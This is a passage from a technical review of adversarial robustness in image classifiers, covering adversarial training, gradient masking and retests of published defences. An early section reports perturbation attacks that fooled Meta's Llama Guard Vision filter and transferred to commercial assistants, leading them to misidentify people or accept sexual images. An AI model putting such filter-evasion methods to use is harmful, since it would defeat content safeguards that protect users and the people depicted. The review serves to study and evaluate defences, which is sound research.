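| 255 | 51.4% | 41% | 31.4% | 25% |

Llama's clean accuracy was 41.6% in the last run. At 4/255 it lost 10.4 points, or 24% of its correct answers.

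Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama is the more robust model because its accuracy fell by fewer points, particularly at large ε. At 2 and 8 steps, however, Llama lost about twice the share of its correct answers that LLaVA did. Its clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own set-up, such as the prompt format.

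The attack was almost certainly too weak. At an ε of 255 an attacker can replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some questions are easy to guess without a picture, and the scoring accepted partial matches, but neither explains why Llama did better at 128 steps than at 4. At 2/255 the attack took only five steps of half a pixel value each. The small drops at small ε are therefore lower bounds on what a stronger attack could achieve, and probably loose ones.

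Another result suggests that such models are easy to fool. Fox and colleagues cite a test of Llama Guard Vision, Meta's content filter for images and text, in which PGD at 8/255 raised the error rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%. If the filter still misjudged every case it had originally got wrong, the attack succeeded on 62% of the cases it had judged correctly.

The other result comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), which ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and sent the perturbed images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or accept sexual images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. These attackers had no access to the commercial models' weights. LLaVA's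 image encoder is a public CLIP model, so it would be surprising if an attacker with full access could change only a tenth of its answers.

### The cost in computing and data

Each iteration of adversarial training includes an attack on the whole batch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training run.

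Much of that computation is avoidable. Wang and colleagues do most of the training on images of 112 × 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then finish with a short period on full-size images with a three-step attack. For a medium-sized vision transformer, the smaller images cut the computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three steps in the first stage would have doubled the computation without improving robust accuracy. Using only one step in the second stage reduced it to 50.6%.

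Adversarial training also needs far more images than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of generated images. With real images alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. By comparison, moving from ViT-B/2 to the larger ViT-L/2, with equally long training, added less than one point of robust accuracy.

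### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report clean accuracy without giving an undefended model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 RobustBench models. The best undefended models reach 99.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The ten most robust models average 5.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 points lower on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the leading network by Bartoldson and colleagues makes about 13 times as many mistakes on clean images as the best undefended model.

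Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same architecture, or the closest available, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points.

The gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and undefended networks can be much smaller than the average. The table by Croce and colleagues includes an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy, only 2.3 points below an undefended network of the same design. Its training set included generated images and the undefended network's did not, so the comparison slightly favours the defence. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 64.02% clean accuracy, compared with 76.52% for the undefended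 one. An attack at 4/255 still succeeds on 45% of the images that the defended ResNet-50 classifies correctly.

Some of the loss in clean accuracy depends on the training settings. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, which puts more weight on the perturbed images, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy changed little, peaking at 71.3% when β was 3. But the invented example shows why some loss may remain at any setting. If the most informative inputs are also the easiest to change, a model must give up some of their information to resist attack.

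### Protection beyond the trained limit

The training problem covers only perturbations within one norm and one ε. In the invented example, the robust model withstands every attack with ε below 1 but fails completely at slightly larger ε, because the attacker can then reverse the strong input. Real models fail more gradually.

Training against one norm gives some protection under others. The billion-weight model by Wang and colleagues was trained only against L∞ attacks, yet it beat the best earlier L∞-trained models by 14.2 points under an L2 limit and 12.9 points under an L1 limit. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated robustness-testing system, attacks ten RobustBench models under all three norms because testing with only one can miss a model's worst failures.

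Adversarially trained models can also do worse than undefended ones on image changes that were not designed as attacks. When Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images, an undefended model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three L∞-trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur. But a developer who expects fog should test for it rather than rely on robust accuracy at 8/255.

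### Scaling and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger models and more data could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. Then they fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. (This β is an exponent, unrelated to the setting in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Better generated images lower both B and E.

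The fitted exponents imply that model and dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the best model has about nine times the weights and trains on about eleven times the images. Earlier researchers had used models that were too large for their datasets. Following the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights to 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous best standard WideResNet had 267 million weights, used the same amount of computation and reached 70.69%.

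The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Matching human performance, which they also estimate at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best model. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors used to train AI models in 2024.

The human figure comes from the three researchers who labelled the 2,629 images this model got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all the other images right, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.5%. Much of the remaining error comes from the 727 images that no longer fit their labels. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

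The two estimates near 90% only loosely support each other. The human estimate rests on three people, and the other extrapolates a curve across many orders of magnitude for one family of networks under one training recipe. Wu and colleagues got past 73.71% with a transformer that saw about 500 million training images, no more than the WideResNet did. Their result doesn't refute the ceiling, since 75% is still far below 90%, but it suggests that the amount of training needed to approach it depends on the architecture. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues gained 11.4 points by using a model five times as large and about a thousand times as much data, so scaling up still helped there.

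### Progress and remaining failures

Some of the leading CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 since 2017 show how the success rate has changed. The first row is for the model by Mądry and colleagues, attacked with Auto-PGD alone. The other rows come from the table by Croce and colleagues.

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.28% | 49% |
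| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 34% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 28% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 24% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |

On an optimistic reading, this is steady progress. The success rate has more than halved while clean accuracy has risen, so the later models are more robust without making more mistakes on ordinary images. ImageNet followed the same course at 4/255, with the success rate falling from 53% against a ResNet-50 released in 2019 to 24% against the current leader.

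The same numbers also support a pessimistic reading. More than a decade after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, attacks still succeed on a fifth of the images in a dataset of small images with ten classes. Gains have also become smaller and require more resources, and Bunzel found no RobustBench model newer than 2024.

Images with changed labels account for only part of the remaining failures. The attack fooled the 2024 leader on 1,997 images that the model had classified correctly. Even if these included all 727 doubtful images, the success rate without the doubtful images would still be about 15%.

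For security, the pessimistic reading matters more, because an attacker can often choose which image to use. If each image offered an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker with ten images would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one that worked. At 21% per image, that chance would be 91%. An undefended model would fail on the first image, so adversarial training makes the attacker's job only slightly harder.

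## How a defence can lower the measured rate and leave the weakness in place

A gradient-based attack can fail on an image that has an adversarial example within ε, because the model's gradients don't lead to it. Researchers call this gradient masking. A defence that masks gradients lowers the measured success rate but leaves the decision boundary roughly where it was, so an attacker who finds a better direction can still cross it. Defensive distillation masked gradients by making them vanish, and training on one-step adversarial examples did so by making them misleading.

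### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It adapts distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate a large one. The method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit z by T:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at 100.

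The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at that temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A handwritten 7 might get 80% for seven and 20% for one.
3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, again at a temperature of 100.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

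Distillation's soft labels were meant to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely, and so remove the "blind spots" that some researchers blamed for adversarial examples. In the first tests on MNIST, the success rate of the JSMA attack fell from 91% at a distillation temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. JSMA uses gradients to pick a few pixels and then changes them drastically, so these figures don't describe small L∞ perturbations. But L-BFGS, DeepFool and FGSM also failed on distilled networks.

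Carlini and Wagner traced most of these failures to the change of temperature in the last step. Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 6, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. To produce the same probabilities at a temperature of 100, a network needs logits of 600, 200 and 0. When the temperature returns to 1, the probability of the second class drops to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, this rounds to zero and the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1.

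These rounded probabilities make the gradient of cross-entropy zero, which can also happen when PGD is used on other models with very large logits. L-BFGS then has no direction to follow and stops, and FGSM returns the original image.

Measurements confirmed the growth in the logits. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an undistilled network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100.

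An attacker can undo this scaling. L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, or replaces cross-entropy with the gap between logits. Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses the logit gap and succeeded on every image. The table gives its mean distances for random target classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and norm | Undistilled network | Distilled network |
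|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where the distances grew by 13% to 25%. On CIFAR-10 they grew by about 80%, but the average L∞ distance only rose from 3.3/255 to 5.9/255, still below the usual limit of 8/255.

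Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the mean distance found by their L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

They also fooled a distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and raised κ, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed all others. At a κ of 40, every example transferred to the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, a κ of about 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

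Vanishing gradients don't explain every failure. One version of JSMA works directly on the logits, where gradients don't vanish, but it still fails because it gives equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes that are very unlikely to be predicted. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's by 15, JSMA won't change that pixel, and larger logits make this flaw worse.

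Dividing the logits by the temperature gives FGSM a usable gradient, yet distilled networks still resisted the attack. Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why, but their iterative attack found an adversarial example for every image, so distillation had not removed the weakness.

### Small gradients near a close boundary

Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, use a linear approximation to show why small gradients hinder one-step attacks. Let p be the probability of the true class. A signed step of size ε should lower it to about

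p − ε × (sum of the absolute slopes of p)

If the gradients are tiny, an attack step should have almost no effect unless the perturbation size ε is very large. Adam and colleagues warn that a low success rate then gives a false sense of security, and they want researchers to report the size of the gradient alongside the success rate.

The approximation uses only the slopes at the original image, which may be a poor guide to what happens further away. In the two-class model used for L-BFGS, one logit leads by 4, the lead shrinks by 2 per unit of distance, and the label changes at a distance of 2. The table shows the effect of multiplying both logits by k.

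| k | Slope of p at the original image | Distance to p = 0.5 predicted from that slope | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 13.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.000037 | about 13,600 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 6 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |

The slope almost disappears while the boundary stays where it was. An attack that moves in proportion to the gradient would barely change the original image. FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, so in this model it would cross the boundary just as easily at any k, until rounding sets the slopes to zero. In a real network it can fail sooner, because where the loss is nearly flat, small irregularities can determine the signs and send the step in a direction that has little to do with the boundary.

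### One-step adversarial training

In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet. Half of the images in each batch were adversarial, made with the attack that takes one step towards the least likely class. The researchers drew a new ε of up to 16/255 for each adversarial image, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that size. The training lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

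| Attack on the trained network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| BIM | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At an ε of 2, the training cut the one-step attack's success rate from 61% to 5%, but it cut the many-step version's rate only from 70% to 62%. BIM succeeded slightly more often against the trained network than against an undefended one at every ε.

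The training had mostly made the one-step attack miss the adversarial examples without removing them. Suppose ε is 2 and the model fails when a certain pixel value rises by 2. Training may change the loss near the original image so that it falls slightly as the pixel value starts to rise. FGSM then lowers the value by 2 and misses the adversarial example. An attack that starts 0.5 above the original value, past the point where the loss stops falling, can still find it by following the loss upward.

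Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples and saw no benefit. They thought much larger networks might be necessary. Later work with PGD succeeded on ImageNet, so their negative result was due more to their set-up than to a limit of the method.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM and tested it with the same attack, and it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% at an ε of 2 and 88.7% at an ε of 8.

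They call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixel values contains information about that label. The patterns from a single step are so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from them.

Two observations support this explanation. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class step scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.8% at an ε of 2. The effect also disappeared with many-step attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise testers to give a one-step attack the model's own prediction instead of the true label.

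They then re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples. It leaked too, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than that, so nobody had noticed the leak.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also work for a while and then fail abruptly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% even on the training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and tested them with 50 iterations of PGD from ten random starts.

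| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven iterations | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under FGSM reveals the collapse in accuracy under PGD. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that accuracy under FGSM jumps just as accuracy under PGD falls. The network has overfitted to FGSM, the weaker attack, rather than to the training images.

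One-step training produces robust networks if the random start and step size are suitable, and in this experiment it took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. Wong and colleagues confirmed the robustness on small MNIST networks with a method that computes it exactly. At an ε of 0.1, the network trained with FGSM provably withstood every perturbation on 96.8% of test images, compared with 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

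Wong and colleagues think the random start helps because it exposes the network to changes of every size up to ε. Without it, nearly every pixel value moves by exactly ε. The same happens with a step of 16/255, because clipping then puts every value at the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead credit the shorter perturbations that a random start produces. The table is consistent with both explanations, because the two failed FGSM settings also gave the longest perturbations.

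In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under seven-step PGD fell to almost zero after 19 passes through CIFAR-10 when the training attack took one step, but it did not collapse when the training attack took two or more. According to *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020), the one-step attack stops producing effective adversarial examples while training continues. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the perturbations made by a ten-step attack shrank as robustness disappeared, which would happen if successive steps partly cancelled out.

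The collapse is so sudden that a developer can catch it by checking PGD accuracy on a few training images, and stop training in time. Wong and colleagues did this for the first network in the table and recovered 38.86% accuracy under PGD, though its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

### Defences that break the gradient by design

One-step training produces a network whose gradients mislead an attack. Other defences include a component that spoils the gradient whatever the network learns. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call the result obfuscated gradients and describe three kinds. They found obfuscated gradients in seven of nine defences from a single conference.

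Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero. Just above 0.7, the code jumps to 1111111000.

To get around this, Athalye and colleagues run the defence unchanged when computing the model's output, but substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, they replace each jump with a ramp. For a filter that returns nearly the same image, such as JPEG compression, they compute the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and apply it to the unfiltered one, as if the filter did nothing. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Using the approximation for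 the output as well works much worse, because the attack then targets a different model.

Defences that use randomness produce stochastic gradients. One such defence resizes each image by a random amount and adds a random border, and another, stochastic activation pruning, switches off randomly chosen units inside the network. A gradient computed once is right only for that random draw. If the gradient for one pixel is 3, −2, 2 and −1 in four draws, the average is 0.5, so a single draw has the wrong sign half the time. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws at every step, and ten draws were enough against stochastic activation pruning.

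Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence applies a network many times in succession, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10¹⁷. One such defence, PixelDefend, uses an image generator to replace each input with a more probable image nearby, and then classifies the replacement.

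An attacker can avoid differentiating through the clean-up process by searching only among images that the process leaves unchanged. If a function h turns any list of numbers z into such an image, the attacker can adjust z using gradients computed through h and the classifier alone. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend more simply, by computing gradients as if the clean-up did nothing.

Diffusion-based purification combines two of these problems. It adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with an image generator, so the defence is both random and very deep. *Auto-ART* cites 2025 research in which the defence's apparent robustness collapsed once the testers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

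### Rough loss surfaces

Averaging over random draws doesn't help if the loss itself is rough. Suppose the loss rises by t when the image moves a distance t, plus a ripple of 0.1 × sin(100t). The ripple is tiny, but it makes the slope swing between −9 and 11, giving it the wrong sign at nearly half of all points. Repeating the calculation at one of those points gives the same wrong answer, but averaging the slope over nearby points gives a value close to 1, the slope without the ripple.

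*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) builds this averaging into PGD. At each iteration, the attack makes several copies of the current image, adds random noise to each, and follows the average gradient. The paper tests the attack on six defences with rough loss surfaces, and four of these defences use randomness. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 iterations for three of the six.

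| Defence | What it does | PGD | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCA | Adds correlated random noise inside the network | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| k-WTA | Uses a discontinuous function inside the network | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| Anti-Adversaries | Adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss jump | 43.6% | 25.9% |

WCA's designers had already averaged over random draws in their own tests, as the 2018 work recommends, but the measured accuracy still fell by 21 points. The new figures are only upper bounds on accuracy under attack.

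### Masking in TRADES

Masking can also appear in adversarial training with many-step attacks. TRADES, the loss behind many of the leading models, is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus β times the largest difference an attack can create between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. They used an ε of 8/255 and changed only the random seed between runs.

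| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 iterations | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 23.9% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that searches at random and uses no gradients. On the unstable network it beat every gradient-based attack, although an attacker with access to the gradients should do at least as well. The unstable network looks like the better of the two when tested with ten-step PGD. A developer who trained several networks and kept the one with the highest PGD accuracy would tend to pick one with masked gradients.

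Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable.

| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The problem was rarer with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, it occurred in one of six runs at a β of 1 and in none at 3 or 6. Most of these runs also kept the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, as developers often do, all three CIFAR-100 runs at a β of 1 were still unstable, but none at a β of 3 was. Their advice not to trust plain TRADES as a baseline is therefore too broad. The evidence of instability concerns low values of β, small batches and high learning rates, and comes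 from one small architecture.

The proposed cause resembles catastrophic overfitting. The training attack perturbs an image to push the network's output away from its output on the clean image, while the weight updates are meant to bring the two outputs together. The network can lower its training loss by reaching a state in which gradient-based attacks have difficulty separating the outputs. In unstable runs, accuracy on images perturbed by the training attack sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean images. This resembles label leaking, although the TRADES attack compares outputs and does not use the true label.

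Some runs recovered on their own after a difficult batch caused an unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues reproduced this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever a measure of masking rose too high. For the seeds that had been unstable, the average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5, which is about the same as the gap in regular runs.

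The RobustBench results for TRADES models are less prone to this error because they use AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. But AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* describes imbalanced gradients, in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and steers the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed to handle the parts separately outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

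## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Since 2018, several groups have tested published defences again with better attacks, usually keeping the designers' original dataset, norm and ε. Accuracy often fell to nearly zero. The defences that kept most of their claimed accuracy were mainly forms of adversarial training.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The table gives the designers' own figure where the retest paper quotes one. The claimed figure for Mądry and colleagues is their result against 20-iteration PGD.

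| Defence | Dataset | Limit, 0 to 1 | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L∞ | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L∞ | – | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005, root-mean-square | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L∞ | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031, L∞ | 32.8% | 0% |
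| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L∞ | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005, root-mean-square | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L∞ | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, L∞ | 16% | 15% |

The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of them as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version's search for a matching image is imperfect, so it alters these examples, and the final attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

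The other two defences are both forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up when they were attacked again. The claim for cascade adversarial training was modest, at 16% accuracy against perturbations up to about half the usual size limit.

The original test of thermometer encoding overstated the defence's robustness because it used a weak attack. The encoding has no useful gradient, so its designers built their own attack, LS-PGA, which works on the encoded values. Against this attack, the network kept 50% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The retest computed gradients using a smooth stand-in for the encoding, and accuracy fell to 1% at 4/255.

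The designers also used LS-PGA for adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. In their own tests, adversarial examples transferred from a different network were more effective than this white-box attack and cut accuracy to 67%, a sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network easier to attack.

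The two random defences failed for a simpler reason. Stochastic activation pruning was originally tested only with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. For random resizing, an attack covering many more of the possible resizings was dismissed as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it produced the chosen wrong label for every image, even when they counted a success only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

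The LID group replied that they had not intended their method as a defence, although their paper had argued that it detects adversarial examples and is hard to evade. The group behind the input transformations replied that one transformation, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it picks the patches. That may be true, but robustness to such an attacker is a weaker property than white-box robustness.

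### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, designers had begun to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially weakened all of them. They write that almost all thirteen had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but their chapters describe three that had not been, or not explicitly.

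Eight of the thirteen have results that fit in one table. All are for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm.

| Defence | ε | Accuracy in earlier test | Accuracy in retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
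| EMPIR | 0.031 (earlier test: 0.1) | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The other five include detectors, a defence against changes to a few pixels, and a defence for speech recognition. One detector had caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of its examples. Another team independently published a very similar attack. The speech defence raised the median change needed to produce a chosen transcript only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

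The ensemble-diversity defence trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its published evaluation covered many attacks, but two results were odd. BIM tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differ only in their starting point. The ensemble also appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model at an ε of 0.02, with 30.4% accuracy compared with 27.8%.

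The designers had run only ten iterations with a step of ε/10, which could explain why BIM did better than PGD. Ten such steps move a pixel value by at most ε. BIM starts at the original value, so it can just reach the limit of +ε or −ε. PGD starts at a random offset, so a pixel that starts at −ε/2 can get no higher than +ε/2.

Tramèr and colleagues kept ε at 0.01, or about 2.6 steps of 1/255, and strengthened the attack in stages:

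| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack added, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

More than half of the claimed robustness disappeared in the first two changes, which need no knowledge of the defence at all.

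The error-correcting codes defence combines many networks that each answer a yes-or-no question. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ε of 0.5, which is half the pixel range. No classifier can really be that accurate under such large perturbations, so the attack must have been failing. The designers took the accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell quickly at first. The attack failed because a needless sequence of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradients numerically unstable.

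Asymmetrical adversarial training seemed sound, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. It trains a separate detector for each class. The original attack tried to raise the score of whichever wrong class's detector was highest, which does not always change the final answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, which lowered the accuracy of the generative version from 55% to 37% and that of a second version from 30% to 11%. More iterations and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so the remaining accuracy is probably real.

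Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the results. Its accuracy in the retest was 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the 42.5% that the underlying model had without blending.

Several of these defences made adversarial training less effective, as thermometer encoding had. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, reached 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same network over 40%. This is probably because the designers trained against an attack that the added component had weakened, so the network was never trained on the adversarial examples that a better attack finds.

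k-Winners-Take-All also shows how much effort a retest can need. The averaging attack that Eustratiadis and colleagues later used left a k-WTA model with 30.7% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each step and left 0.16%. The two models may have differed, but a figure of 30% after one retest clearly need not be the end of the matter.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted every group of designers before publication. All but one replied, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

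### A standard set of attacks on over 50 models

Both retests needed experts to study each defence by hand. In 2020, Croce and Hein instead ran AutoAttack, their fixed set of attacks, on more than 50 published models. According to the summary in *Auto-ART*, in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

The size of the drops in accuracy matters more than the number of models affected. A slightly stronger attack will lower almost any model's accuracy a little, so drops in all but one model would be unsurprising even if every original test had been careful. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, lost less than two points of accuracy under Auto-PGD. A drop of more than 10 points means that the original test missed adversarial examples for more than a tenth of the test images.

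Nobody had adapted the attacks to these models, so the new figures were still upper bounds on the models' robustness. Designers could have found most of the failures they missed with a general-purpose tool. In that sense, the result reflects worse on the original tests than the 2018 and 2020 studies do, because those studies used attacks that took some ingenuity to build.

### Which defences get retested

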